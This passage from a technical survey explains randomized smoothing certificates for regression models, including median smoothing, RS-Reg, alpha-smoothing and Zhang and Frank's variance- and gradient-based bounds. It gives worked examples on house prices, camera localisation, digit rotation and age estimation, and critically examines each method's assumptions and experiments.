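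*Average precision* (AP) summarises a detector's precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects it finds) across a range of confidence thresholds. Certified AP is a lower bound on the AP under any attack of the stated size.

| Detector | AP, original | AP, smoothed | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
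| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Smoothing reduced each detector's AP by more than a third before any attack, and very little of the remaining AP was certifiable. The two detectors that were initially more accurate did worse after smoothing. Most of YOLOv3's remaining AP was due to the denoiser, without which its smoothed AP was 9.5% and its certified AP was 0.4%.

The certified figures probably understate the detector's robustness. A known attack on the smoothed YOLOv3 lowered its recall by only 1.1%, which Chiang and colleagues take as a sign that their bound is loose. But the attack estimated its direction from only five noisy copies at each of 20 steps, so a stronger attack might lower recall further.

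The results also depend heavily on the radius. On 500 images at a strict confidence threshold, YOLOv3's precision was 89% without an attack, but its certified precision was 63% at r = 0.1 and 16% at r = 0.5. Recall fell more slowly, from 16% to 13% and then 7%. Certified precision falls faster because its denominator is the largest number of boxes that any attack could produce, which grows with r.

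### Later uses

Median smoothing has done better on problems with fewer inputs and outputs. In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) applied it to models that use nine observed positions to predict where a pedestrian will walk. The median gave considerably narrower intervals than the mean, and the mean also required clipping the predictions to a fixed range.

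For an attack of ℓ2 length 0.1, they compared the ordinary error in each pedestrian's final position with the largest error that the certified limits allow:

| Model | Original error (m) | Smoothed error (m) | Certified error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 |

Smoothing raised the error by between 2% and 8%, a much smaller loss of accuracy than in object detection. Models with lower smoothed error had higher certified error, so a developer who chose by average error alone would pick the model with the weakest guarantee.

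Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, certified systems that locate the car ahead in three dimensions from a camera and a laser scanner. Their attacker rotates or moves the car, which changes the input far more than a small ℓ2 ball allows. They therefore divide the range of angles or distances into small steps and certify each step separately. They report 100% certified accuracy for detecting a rotated car in a driving simulator and 53% for locating its bounding box. The proof assumes that the input changes regularly within each step, and they checked this assumption by experiment.

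Other researchers have certified image quality scores. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) applies median smoothing to blind image quality assessment, adding noise to the image itself. *FS-IQA* (2025) adds the noise to features that a network extracts from the image. Its median theorem therefore bounds the effect of changes to those features, and a further step has to relate these to changes in the pixels.

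Some outputs, such as whole images, have no natural order, so they have no ordinary median. *Center Smoothing* (2021) instead finds a point whose median distance to the noisy outputs is as small as possible.

A single summary can also mislead when the noisy predictions form separate groups. In an example from Figueiredo and colleagues, another car at a junction may turn now or wait, and the average of the two predicted paths matches neither. Their method first groups the predictions, then certifies a region for each group. In tests on a simulated drone with several safe routes around obstacles, it reduced collisions by 90% compared with earlier smoothing.

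### Assumptions and costs

The guarantee requires no assumption about how the data were generated or how the model works, but it covers only attacks with an ℓ2 length of at most r. This includes every attack with an ℓ1 length of at most r, since a change's ℓ2 length never exceeds its ℓ1 length. As with any ℓ2 certificate, covering an attacker who can change every feature by r requires a much larger radius. The noise has the same standard deviation in every feature, so the features need comparable scales. Huang and colleagues instead use a different noise level for each sensor, and the proof can be adjusted to match. Adding noise to a yes-or-no feature also produces inputs that describe no real house.

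The binomial calculation is valid only if the noise samples are independent draws from the stated Gaussian distribution. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) accounts for rounding errors in a procedure for classifiers, and the procedure's certified accuracy on ImageNet is almost identical to that of the standard method.

Computation is a more serious obstacle. *LipSSD* (2026), which trains detectors to be less sensitive to attacks but doesn't certify them, considers 2,000 runs per image too slow for many uses where delay matters. It also judges that formal verification can't yet handle large detectors. Computation is fast for small inputs. Bahari and colleagues needed 100 runs per prediction, which took less than 0.1 seconds on one graphics card. But a bank that pays for each query would pay 100 times as much per valuation,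 however quickly the answers arrived.

Raising σ allows a larger radius for the same percentiles, but it also obscures more of the input. Cohen and colleagues trained their ImageNet classifiers on noisy images to reduce the resulting loss of accuracy, but accuracy without an attack still fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. Bahari and colleagues found the same tradeoff in regression: as σ grew, certified intervals narrowed and errors increased. With enough noise, the smoothed model would give nearly the same output for every input, so its certificates would be strong but uninformative, like those of a constant predictor.

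## Certifying the probability of an acceptable output

A median certificate limits how far a prediction can move, and the user then decides whether that limit is acceptable. A user who already knows which outputs are acceptable can start from there, and ask how likely the prediction is to stay among them under attack. Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, a preprint that became a journal article in 2025, define a certificate that answers this question. The user chooses a region of acceptable outputs and a probability P. A randomised model g has certified radius r at the input x if, for every δ of ℓ2 length at most r,

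Pr(g(x + δ) is acceptable) ≥ P

The probability is taken over the noise that the model adds to its input. The house and the attack stay fixed, so the guarantee is pointwise. If a model has several outputs, each output has its own acceptable range and must satisfy the condition separately.

### One noisy prediction

The simplest randomised model adds Gaussian noise e to the input once and returns f(x + e). Let p be the probability that this output is acceptable when nobody attacks. By the Gaussian shift bound, an attack of length r leaves a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This is at least P as long as Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ≥ Φ⁻¹(P), so the certified radius is

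r = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P))

If p equals P, the radius is zero. If p is smaller than P, the radius is negative, because the noisy model misses the user's target even without an attack. At P = 50%, the formula becomes σΦ⁻¹(p), which is Cohen and colleagues' radius for a classifier that only reports whether the output is acceptable.

Rekavandi and colleagues call this the certificate of the base model. However, it applies to f(x + e), not to the plain prediction f(x), which could be unacceptable even if nearly all the noisy outputs are acceptable.

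In the linear house-price model with σ = 0.1, the noisy predictions for our house have a mean of $320,000 and a standard deviation of $50,000. Suppose a lender accepts any valuation up to $420,000 and wants P = 80%. That limit is two standard deviations above the mean, so p is 97.7% and the radius is 0.1 × (2 − 0.84) = 0.116, which is exact for this model.

If the lender also rejects valuations below $220,000, p falls to 95.4% and the radius to 0.085. An attack of size 0.115 would still leave an 80% chance of an acceptable output. As with the house on the coast road, however, the certificate has to allow for the possibility that all the bad outputs lie on the side the attacker pushes towards, even though half of them lie on the other side here.

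As with the percentiles, the user has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, using a lower confidence limit from the binomial distribution. The certificate therefore involves two probabilities. For example, the user may have 95% confidence that, under any attack of size r, the output is acceptable with probability at least 80%.

### Why averaging needs extra conditions

Combining several noisy predictions should make an acceptable result more likely, and *RS-Reg* first does this by averaging them. But a single extreme output can move the mean outside any range, so the paper proposes three ways to address this problem.

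When n is large, the average of n outputs at x + δ is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem, and its variance shrinks as n grows. If the expected output at x + δ is inside the acceptable region, a large enough sample almost always gives an acceptable average. Rekavandi and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't give a certified radius, because the expected output depends on the attack δ, which is unknown.

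Suppose every output lies between zero and $1 million, and the lender accepts $220,000 to $420,000. Suppose also that the acceptable outputs still average $320,000 under attack. In the worst case, every bad output is $1 million, and the mean stays acceptable only if at most 14.7% of outputs are bad. Even with a very large sample, each output therefore needs at least an 85.3% chance of being acceptable. That is stricter than the 80% required of a single noisy prediction, so averaging reduces the certified radius from 0.085 to 0.064. If outputs can't exceed $600,000, the permitted share of bad outputs rises to 31%, and the radius to 0.120.

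The assumption about the acceptable outputs is hard to justify. An attack of size 0.1 can raise every noisy prediction of the linear model by $50,000, and the acceptable predictions then average about $356,000. The theorem has a margin for such shifts, but the user would have to know in advance the largest shift a permitted attack could cause.

**A widened region.** This version drops that assumption and works for samples of any size, though it still needs bounded outputs. The user tests individual outputs against the original range, but the guarantee for their average covers a wider one. For example, the lender might test outputs against an upper limit of $420,000 but accept an average of up to $520,000. Even if every acceptable output is $420,000 and every bad one is $1 million, the average stays within the wider limit as long as at most 17% are bad. Without any widening, a single bad output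 could push the average out of range. A user who can't accept a wider range can shrink the range used in the test, which lowers p and therefore the radius.

Rekavandi and colleagues tested the widened region on a model that estimates a camera's position from a photograph. They widened the region by 200%, so a tolerance of 5 metres became 15. Averaging reduced the model's error but was less useful for increasing the certified radius. They attribute this mainly to the wide range of possible outputs.

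### Trimming the outputs

Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, replace the mean with a trimmed mean. The method, α-smoothing, makes a prediction in three steps:

1. Run the base model on n noisy copies of the input.
2. Sort the outputs and drop αn of them from each end, rounding αn to the nearest whole number.
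3. Average the rest.

Suppose the acceptable region is an interval and at most αn outputs fall outside it. Sorting puts the outputs that are too low at one end of the list and those that are too high at the other, so trimming removes them all. The remaining outputs lie in the interval, and so does their average. This holds however extreme the bad outputs were, so the method needs no limit on the range of the outputs.

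If more than αn outputs are bad, they could all be on the same side. At least one would then survive the trimming and might be large enough to spoil the average. The proof counts every such case as a failure. If each output is acceptable with probability q, independently of the others, the trimmed mean is acceptable with probability at least

Σ (from k = 0 to αn) of C(n, k)(1 − q)ᵏqⁿ⁻ᵏ

which is the chance of at most αn bad outputs. With n = 50 and q = 0.90, the bound is as follows:

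| Trimming fraction α | Outputs dropped from each end | Guaranteed chance of an acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 0.62 |
| 0.14 | 7 | 0.88 |
| 0.15 | 8 | 0.94 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 0.99 |

On average, five of the 50 outputs are bad, so dropping exactly five from each end leaves a large chance of failure. Trimming improves on a single output only if α exceeds the expected share of bad outputs by some margin. Rekavandi and colleagues put the threshold for this example at α = 0.136, but because of the rounding it is really 0.15.

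To find the certified radius, the user works backwards. First, find the q for which the binomial bound equals P. Then find the largest attack that leaves each noisy output with at least that chance of being acceptable. The answer is the earlier formula with q in place of P:

r = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Suppose p and P are both 0.99 and σ is 0.1. A single noisy prediction has a radius of zero because p equals P. With 50 outputs and α = 0.2, each output needs only a 0.90 chance of being acceptable, and the radius rises to 0.1 × (2.326 − 1.282), or about 0.104. The increase doesn't depend on p, so for given values of n, α, P and σ, trimming adds the same amount to the radius at every input.

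The formula also extends to other norms, with the usual division by √d for attacks measured in ℓ∞.

### Comparison with the median certificate

Chiang and colleagues' median certificate had already covered continuous, unbounded outputs, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that nobody had analysed smoothing for regression networks with such outputs. For a median, their certificate is at least as strong as α-smoothing's. As α nears one half and the sample grows, α-smoothing's radius approaches σΦ⁻¹(p), which is 0.169 for the lender who accepts $220,000 to $420,000. For the same house, the percentile method certifies a radius of 0.2, the exact radius for the linear model.

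The percentile method does better because it treats outputs that are too high separately from those that are too low. A median stays below an upper limit as long as more than half of the outputs do, however many are too low. The binomial bound for α-smoothing adds the two kinds of bad output together. But with n = 50 and α = 0.2, the trimmed mean stays within the limits even with 20 bad outputs if ten are too high and ten too low, so counting each side separately could also give trimmed means a better certificate.

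In return, α-smoothing lets the user choose how much to trim by setting α. Trimming less includes more of the outputs in the average, which can make the prediction more accurate when few of them are extreme. The guarantee also covers the prediction the user receives, which is calculated from n outputs, rather than an exact median that the user can only estimate.

### A test on a known function

Rekavandi and colleagues first tested α-smoothing on the function f(x) = 10 sin(2x₁) + 2(x₂ − 2)³. They calculated certificates at the 25 points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 4, using a tolerance of 6, P = 80%, σ = 0.15 and n = 10,000. As expected, the radii were larger where the function was smoother. Under the formula, trimming adds about 0.07 to each radius at α = 0.35 and about 0.12 at α = 0.49.

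They then attacked each point repeatedly, choosing δ at random within the certified radius, and computed the trimmed mean from only five outputs. This mean was acceptable almost every time at all 25 points. Single noisy predictions gave much more variable results, although the attacks on them were smaller.

The attacks were random, so this is a mild test, though it could still have revealed an error in the certificates. The earlier paper reports a similar test on a slightly different function, in which single noisy predictions succeeded only a little more often than the required 80% at some points. The single-prediction certificate was therefore fairly tight at those points, whereas α-smoothing's success rate near 100% suggests that its certificate is conservative.

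### Locating a camera

The larger test used DSAC*, a model that estimates a camera's position from a photograph. Errors of this kind matter to a robot or a self-driving car that navigates by camera. The photographs came from three outdoor scenes in Cambridge, England, part of the Cambridge Landmarks dataset:

| Scene | Images | Tolerance | Required probability P | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
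| Great Court | 760 | 5 m | 80% | 0.05 |
| King's College | 343 | 1 m | 80% | 0.08 |
| St Mary's Church | 530 | 5 m | 90% | 0.1 |

A position has three coordinates, and the definition applies to each separately. The theorem's wording suggests that the whole position is acceptable with probability P, but the proof treats the coordinates one at a time. If the coordinates fail on different runs, all three could be acceptable together as little as 40% of the time when P is 80%, and 70% when P is 90%.

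For each image, the researchers estimated p from 100 noisy copies and made the prediction from 10, with α = 0.35. If αn = 3.5 rounds up to 4, the procedure drops eight of the ten outputs and averages the middle two, which gives the median.

They estimate p with 75% confidence, so up to a quarter of the lower limits for p could be above the true value, which would make the radius too large. Each image needs three such limits. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the standard practice for classifiers as an error probability of 0.1%, with 100,000 samples.

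The low confidence level makes the radii considerably larger. Suppose all 100 noisy copies of a Great Court photograph give acceptable outputs, which is the best possible result. At 75% confidence, the lower limit for p is 98.6%, and with four outputs dropped from each end the radius is about 0.088. At 99.9% confidence, the limit falls to 93.3% and the radius to 0.053.

Even the larger radius covers only small changes. Each photograph has 480 × 854 pixels, or about 1.2 million colour values. If those values run from 0 to 1, an attack of length 0.088 could change one value by 22 levels out of 255, or every value by 0.02 of a level.

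### What the certified median error measures

The researchers summarised each scene by its *certified median error*. For an attack of size r, they measured the distance between the smoothed prediction and the true position for each image. If r was larger than the image's certified radius, they added a 1.5-metre penalty. They then took the median over all images.

By this measure, α-smoothing did better than the base model at every attack size in all three scenes. On Great Court, its results were close to those *RS-Reg* achieved only by widening the acceptable region from 5 metres to 15. Rekavandi and colleagues attribute the improvement both to trimming, which removes outliers and so makes the positions more accurate, and to larger radii, which mean that fewer images incur the penalty.

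Despite its name, the certified median error is not an upper limit on the error under attack. Its first part is the error measured under the perturbations tested, and a stronger attack could increase it. The penalty for lacking a certificate is arbitrary, so an image whose predicted position could move by 50 metres gets the same 1.5 metres as one whose predicted position could barely move. The median also doesn't reflect how large the errors are on the worst-affected images. The measure is useful for comparing methods under the same settings, but a navigation system couldn't use it as a safety margin.

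Some images received no certificate because their estimated p was too low even without an attack. The examples in the paper have difficult lighting, an awkward viewpoint or an obstructed view. Rekavandi and colleagues plot the negative radii of these images without rounding them up to zero, and explain that a large negative value means the user set too tight a tolerance or too high a P. A wider tolerance might therefore produce a certificate for the same image.

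They also tested different settings on 50 randomly chosen Great Court images. Making the prediction from 20 or 30 outputs instead of 10 hardly changed the results. A larger α gave larger radii, while a smaller one gave slightly lower median errors under weak attacks. Raising the confidence level, which they tested only up to 95%, reduced the radii.

### Where to centre the acceptable region

Both papers formally define the acceptable region as centred on the true value y, but the accompanying text in the α-smoothing paper describes the user as setting it around f(x), the base model's prediction. The deployed prediction is the trimmed mean of the noisy outputs, so neither description centres the region on it.

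A user can check a region around y only on test cases, where the true value is known. A region around the base model's prediction, f(x), can be used at deployment, but it can mislead a customer who sees only the smoothed prediction. If the base model predicts $320,000, the smoothed model predicts $340,000 and the tolerance is $30,000, an attacked prediction of $290,000 would satisfy the certificate even though it is $50,000 below the customer's original quote.

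The choice also affects how to interpret the camera test. All the predicted positions off the camera's path received negative radii. These predictions were wrong, because the camera took every photograph on the path. If the region is around the true position, an error well beyond the tolerance automatically rules out a certificate. If the region is around f(x), a wrong but stable prediction could still have been certified, so the negative radii would show that these predictions were unstable as well as wrong.

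Zhang and Frank argue that a user can centre these certificates on the smoothed prediction in practice, but that doing so "invalidates their theoretical guarantees". They therefore kept the region around f(x) in their 2026 comparison of α-smoothing with their own method.

Their objection is right about the most obvious shortcut, which is to compute the trimmed mean from, say, 100 outputs, draw the acceptable region around it, and then count how many of the same 100 outputs fall inside. Those outputs helped determine where the region is, so they aren't independent tests of it, and the binomial confidence limit doesn't apply.

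A second batch of noisy copies solves this problem. The user computes the prediction from the first batch, fixes the region around it, and estimates p from the second. The shift bound holds for any fixed region, and Rekavandi and colleagues remark that their base-model theorem holds for any region the user chooses. The binomial argument for trimming requires only that the region be an interval. With this change, the certificate means that a new run of the smoothed model, at any input within r, will give a result within ε of the quoted prediction with probability at least P.

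Smoothing for classifiers already works this way. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) explains that Cohen and colleagues' procedure uses one set of samples to choose the most common label and another to bound its probability. The centring problem is therefore a flaw in how the regression papers state and apply their certificate, and correcting it takes only some extra runs of the model.

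### When the output falls outside the region

The definition in *RS-Reg* explicitly allows a share of 1 − P of the outputs to be unacceptable. At P = 80%, up to one attacked prediction in five can therefore fall outside the acceptable region, by any distance.

If the system draws new noise each time, an attacker can submit the same altered input repeatedly until an output is unacceptable. Ten attempts give up to an 89% chance of at least one unacceptable output at P = 80%, and up to about 10% at P = 99%. Reusing the same noise would prevent this, but the guarantee assumes that the noise is independent of the attack. An attacker who learns the noise can choose a δ that works against it.

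For a single noisy prediction, P can't exceed p, so the chance of failure under attack is at least as large as it was without one. Trimming removes this limit. With α = 0.2 and a 0.90 chance that each output is acceptable, the trimmed mean fails at most 0.9% of the time with 50 outputs and 0.08% with 100. The guaranteed probability approaches 1 as the number of outputs grows, provided that each output's chance of being bad stays below α. A user can choose a much higher P than the 80% and 90% in the camera test, but each prediction then takes more model runs.

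## Certificates from the mean, variance and gradient of noisy predictions

α-smoothing only records whether each noisy prediction is acceptable, so a price $1 over the limit counts the same as one $1 million over. The sizes of the predictions contain more information. If the smoothed model g returns their average, a user can combine a few statistics, such as their variance, to limit how far an attack can move it.

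### Outputs within a known range

Suppose every output of the base model lies between −M and M. An attack of ℓ2 length r can then move the average by at most

2M(2Φ(r/2σ) − 1)

We can derive this by rescaling the outputs to run from 0 to 1 and letting p be their average. The Gaussian shift bound holds for such averages as well as for probabilities, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that the base model need not be smooth. After the attack, the average is therefore at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). The largest possible rise occurs when Φ⁻¹(p) = −r/2σ, and it equals Φ(r/2σ) − Φ(−r/2σ) = 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1. Multiplying this by 2M, the width of the original range, gives the formula.

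For prices between zero and $1 million and r = σ, the limit is $383,000. Knowing the average can lower it. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) gives a matching limit on the slope of the smoothed function. This slope limit is largest when the average is in the middle of the range and shrinks towards either end.

The formula holds at every input and requires no sampling, but it gives a nearly constant model the same radius as an erratic one. With σ = 0.5 and a tolerance of $20,000, the certified radius is only 0.025.

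### The worst model with a given variance

Zhang and Frank measure statistics of the noisy predictions at one input. They then consider all base models with the same statistics and look for the one whose average prediction an attack can move furthest. The real model is one of these candidates, so an attack can't move its average prediction further than it moves the worst candidate's.

The simplest version uses only the variance of the noisy predictions, C. Let v be a noisy copy of x, and let ρ(v) be the probability density of v after the attack divided by its density before. The bound follows in four steps:

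1. The average prediction after the attack equals the average of f(v)ρ(v) over the original noise. The shift is therefore the average of f(v)(ρ(v) − 1).
2. ρ(v) − 1 averages zero, so subtracting the constant g(x) from f(v) changes nothing. The shift is the average of (f(v) − g(x))(ρ(v) − 1).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of f(v) times the standard deviation of ρ(v).
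4. For Gaussian noise, the variance of ρ(v) is exp(r²/σ²) − 1.

The shift is therefore at most √(C(exp(r²/σ²) − 1)). Setting this equal to the tolerance ε and solving for r gives the certified radius:

r = σ√log(1 + ε²/C)

Zhang and Frank derive the same result with the calculus of variations, a method for finding the function that maximises a quantity. Their derivation also gives the worst-case model, whose outputs grow exponentially in the direction of the attack. Because such a model exists, the variance alone can't give a larger radius.

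Suppose σ is 0.5, and the standard deviation of the noisy predictions and the tolerance are both $20,000. In units of $100,000, C is 0.04 and ε is 0.2, so ε²/C is 1 and the radius is 0.5 × √log 2 = 0.416. This radius is more than 16 times the one computed from the range alone.

A bound based on the variance can still be loose. For the linear house-price model with r = σ = 0.25, the noisy predictions have a standard deviation of $125,000, and the formula bounds the shift at $164,000, while the true worst shift is $125,000.

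### Adding the gradient

The bound is loose for the linear model because it allows for an exponential curve where the model has a constant slope. Measuring the slope rules out that curve. Let G be the length of the gradient of g at x, which is how fast the smoothed prediction changes in its steepest direction.

A linear function with this gradient has variance σ²G² under the noise. C can't be smaller than that, and C − σ²G² is the variance left over for bends and jumps. Splitting both factors in step 2 into a linear part and a remainder gives a new limit on the shift:

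rG + √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²)

The first term is the effect of moving along the slope, and the second limits the effect of everything else. The limit increases with r, so a program can find the certified radius by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. With σ = 0.5, C = 0.04 and ε = 0.2, as before, the results are:

| Gradient length G | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Not measured | 0.416 |
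| 0 | 0.535 |
| 0.2 | 0.444 |
| 0.333 | 0.416 |
| 0.4 | 0.500 |

When the gradient is zero, a small attack can change the prediction only through curvature, so the radius is large. At G = 0.4, the slope accounts for all of the variance, so the model must be linear and the radius is exactly ε/G. Measuring G = 0.333 doesn't enlarge the certified radius, because the worst model for this variance and tolerance already has that slope.

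A steeper slope can therefore mean a smaller or a larger radius. Zhang and Frank estimate G from a sample, so they compute the radius across the whole confidence interval for G and keep the smallest value.

Estimating the gradient doesn't require access to the model's parameters. By Stein's lemma, multiplying each noisy prediction by its noise vector, averaging the products and dividing by σ² estimates the gradient of g. The certificate needs only the gradient's length, because it assumes the attacker knows the direction. With many input variables, estimating every component accurately would take far too many samples.

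The house on the coast road shows what each statistic contributes. The model predicts $400,000 for positions between 0.3 and 0.9 and $200,000 elsewhere. For a house at 0.6 with r = σ = 0.25, the average noisy prediction is $354,000:

| What the user knows | Certified interval for the average |
|---|---|
| Average, and a range of $0 to $1 million | $85,000 to $734,000 |
| Average and variance | $244,000 to $464,000 |
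| Average, variance and gradient | $283,000 to $425,000 |

The gradient is zero because the house is in the middle of the expensive stretch. An attack of this size can lower the average to $313,000 and can't raise it, so the last interval is still too wide. But it doesn't require a known range, and it is narrower than the median certificate, which runs from $200,000 to $400,000.

### Using the range as well

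The worst-case models in these calculations have outputs that grow without limit. If the actual model's outputs must stay between −M and M, many of those worst-case models are impossible, and excluding them can increase the certified radius.

Zhang and Frank's full certificate uses the mean, variance and gradient together with M. The mean matters because an attack can't raise the predictions much if they already average close to M.

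The worst model now combines an exponential curve with a straight line, and its output is clipped to between −M and M. No simple formula gives how far the attack moves its average, so a program adjusts three numbers until the model's mean, variance and gradient match the measured ones, then computes this shift. It repeats this for different values of r to find the largest that keeps the shift within the tolerance.

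The search over all functions of hundreds of pixels becomes tractable because it reduces to functions of a single variable. Zhang and Frank prove that the worst attack points along the gradient. Any other direction leaves part of the slope at right angles to the attack, where it contributes to the variance without shifting the mean. For an attack along the gradient, they replace each candidate model with its average over all perpendicular directions. This leaves the mean, the gradient and the shift unchanged, cannot increase the variance, and keeps the outputs within the range.

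Knowing the variance does not always tighten the limit. If a model returns only −M or M, its variance is the largest possible for its mean, and the mean and variance together give the same limit as the Gaussian shift bound, which uses only the mean and the range.

### Rotated digits and ages

Zhang and Frank compared their certificates with α-smoothing on two image tasks. In the first, a network estimates the rotation, between −180° and 180°, of a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection. They used 100 test images of 784 pixels each, with a tolerance of 10° and 10,000 noisy copies per image.

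In the second task, a pretrained network called MiVOLO-v2 estimates people's ages from photographs in the UTKFace collection. They again used 100 images, now with 64 × 64 pixels in colour, a tolerance of six years and 5,000 noisy copies. The mean certified radii at each noise level were as follows:

| Noise level σ | Digits: full certificate | Digits: α-smoothing | Ages: full certificate | Ages: α-smoothing |
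|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.078 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.097 |
| 0.12 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.239 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.002 | 0.617 | 0.147 |
| 0.50 | 0.156 | 0.000 | 1.520 | 0.526 |
| 0.75 | 0.207 | 0.000 | 2.152 | 0.817 |

The main comparison uses each method's best noise level. On the digits, the full certificate has a mean radius of 0.210 at σ = 0.75, compared with 0.120 for α-smoothing at σ = 0.06. (The table has 0.207 because it uses 95% confidence instead of 90%.) The full certificate gives every image a positive radius, while α-smoothing abstains on six images, which means it certifies a radius of zero for them.

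For age prediction, both methods do best at σ = 0.75, where the mean radius is 2.152 for the full certificate and 0.817 for α-smoothing, which abstains on 59 of the 100 images. α-smoothing has the larger radius on 24 images, by an average of 0.234. On the other 76, the full certificate's average advantage is 1.830. A radius of 2.152 covers an attack that changes every colour value in the photograph by about 5 levels out of 255.

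Measuring the gradient usually increases the mean radius. Without it, the best mean radii are 0.090 on the digits and 1.651 on the ages. But at σ = 0.06 on the digits, adding the gradient lowers the mean radius from 0.090 to 0.078. Adding it can't shrink the radius when all the statistics are exact, so the loss probably comes from uncertainty in the estimated gradient. At this noise level, α-smoothing does better than either version.

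### When the noise changes the prediction

Zhang and Frank choose σ to maximise the mean certified radius, which favours heavy noise even when the noise makes the predictions uninformative. Their certificate measures deviation from the smoothed prediction, so it doesn't account for how far the noise has moved that prediction from f(x). The α-smoothing region is centred on f(x), so this shift makes certification harder.

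The difference is easy to calculate in one of their simpler tests, where f(x) = x₁² + x₂² and averaging over the noise adds 2σ² everywhere. With a tolerance of 0.5, their method does best at σ = 0.5, where the smoothed prediction is 0.5 too high even without an attack, which uses up the whole tolerance around f(x). Its mean radius there is 0.250, compared with 0.231 for α-smoothing at σ = 0.1, where the smoothed prediction is only 0.02 too high.

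The abstentions on the age task suggest something similar. With the settings Zhang and Frank used, α-smoothing abstains unless about 54% of the noisy predictions are within six years of the base model's original estimate. It abstained on 59 of the 100 photographs, so for each of those, more than about 46% of the noisy predictions were outside that range. The base model's average error was already 6.73 years, more than the six-year tolerance, and Zhang and Frank report that the smoothed model's average error increases with σ.

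On the digits at σ = 0.75, the certificate that uses the mean, variance and range has an average radius of 0.064. By the variance formula, an image with that radius must have noisy predictions with a standard deviation of at least about 117°. Angles chosen uniformly at random between −180° and 180° have a standard deviation of 104°, so the network seems to retain little information about the rotation at this noise level.

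Yet Zhang and Frank report that 95% of the images have a prediction within 10° of the true angle and a certified radius of at least 0.15, compared with 39% for α-smoothing. An ordinary average of such scattered angles could hardly be so accurate, so the 95% may refer to predictions computed another way, such as with a circular average, which treats −180° and 180° as the same angle.

Even at face value, this score is weaker than certified accuracy as defined earlier. It requires the clean prediction to be within 10° of the truth and allows an attack to move it by another 10°, so the final error could be as large as 20°.

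These problems make the size of the improvement over α-smoothing hard to judge, but they don't affect the mathematics. Zhang and Frank are also right that a customer receives the smoothed prediction. A fairer comparison would centre both certificates on that prediction, which α-smoothing can do with a second batch of noisy copies, and would choose σ for accuracy under attack instead of for radius.

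### Checking the certificates with attacks

Zhang and Frank also attacked the digit predictions at σ = 0.5 to see how conservative the full certificate is. For each image, they used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the attack in the direction that moves the prediction most and shrinks it whenever it exceeds the size limit. They searched for the largest radius at which no attack they found moved the prediction by more than 10°.

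For 18 images, this radius reached the search limit of 5. For the other 82, the radii found by attack averaged 3.4 times the certified ones. A better attack might succeed at smaller radii, so 3.4 is an upper estimate of how much the certificate understates robustness on those 82 images.

Two of the 100 certificates failed because an attack within the certified radius moved the prediction by more than the tolerance. Their certified radii were 2.6 and 1.5 times the radii found by attack. Zhang and Frank attribute both failures to sampling error and point out that 95% confidence allows up to 5% of certificates to be wrong.

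That explanation fits the number of failures better than their size. In a separate test on one digit, certified radii computed from 10,000 noisy copies were within 5% of the value from a much larger sample. A 5% error would not make a radius 2.6 times too large, although radii for other images may be harder to estimate.

The averaging method is another possible cause of the two failures. In the attack test, Zhang and Frank averaged the angles around the circle, so 175° and −175° gave 180°. The certificate covers the ordinary average, which is 0° for these two angles. When the noisy predictions are widely scattered, a small attack can change the circular average a lot while barely changing the ordinary one. The test therefore doesn't directly check the quantity the theorem bounds, and this affects the ratio of 3.4 as well as the two failures.

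### Confidence in the estimates

The formulas are exact when the user knows the true variance and gradient, but in practice both are estimated from a sample. Zhang and Frank acknowledge that their confidence intervals are not guaranteed to be strictly valid, because they assume that the estimates follow a normal distribution, which is only approximately true for a finite sample. The median certificate and α-smoothing don't have this problem, because they use counts of outputs, for which the binomial distribution gives exact limits.

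Rare, extreme outputs can make the approximation fail badly. Suppose noisy price predictions have a standard deviation of $20,000, except that one in 100,000 is $100 million too high. A sample of 10,000 misses these outputs about 90% of the time. When it does, the variance formula gives a radius of 0.416 for σ = 0.5 and a tolerance of $20,000. The true variance is about 250 times larger and gives a radius of 0.03. If the extreme outputs all lie on the side the attacker moves towards, an attack of size 0.416 makes them 30 times more common and raises the average by about $29,000.

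Clipping the outputs to a known range prevents such extremes and also allows rigorous limits on the mean. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) notes that repeated sampling gives upper and lower limits on a bounded average that hold with high probability. Zhang and Frank use the sample mean without such limits in the digit experiment, arguing that its error is small compared with the uncertainty in the other statistics.

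As with the median, the certificate applies to the exact average, not the sample average that the customer receives. If the noisy angles have a standard deviation of 117°, the average of 100 copies has a standard error of nearly 12°, larger than the tolerance. With 10,000 copies, the standard error falls to about 1.2°. Each certificate on the digits took 5 to 10 seconds on an A100 data-centre processor.

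In the comparison, Zhang and Frank set the "success probability" of both methods to 0.9, but the term has two meanings:

- In α-smoothing, it is the probability that one run of the smoothed model gives an acceptable output under attack. A valid certificate still allows up to 10% of runs to fail.
- In Zhang and Frank's method, it is the confidence that the sample produced a valid certificate. A valid certificate covers every attack within the radius, but up to 10% of certificates may be invalid.

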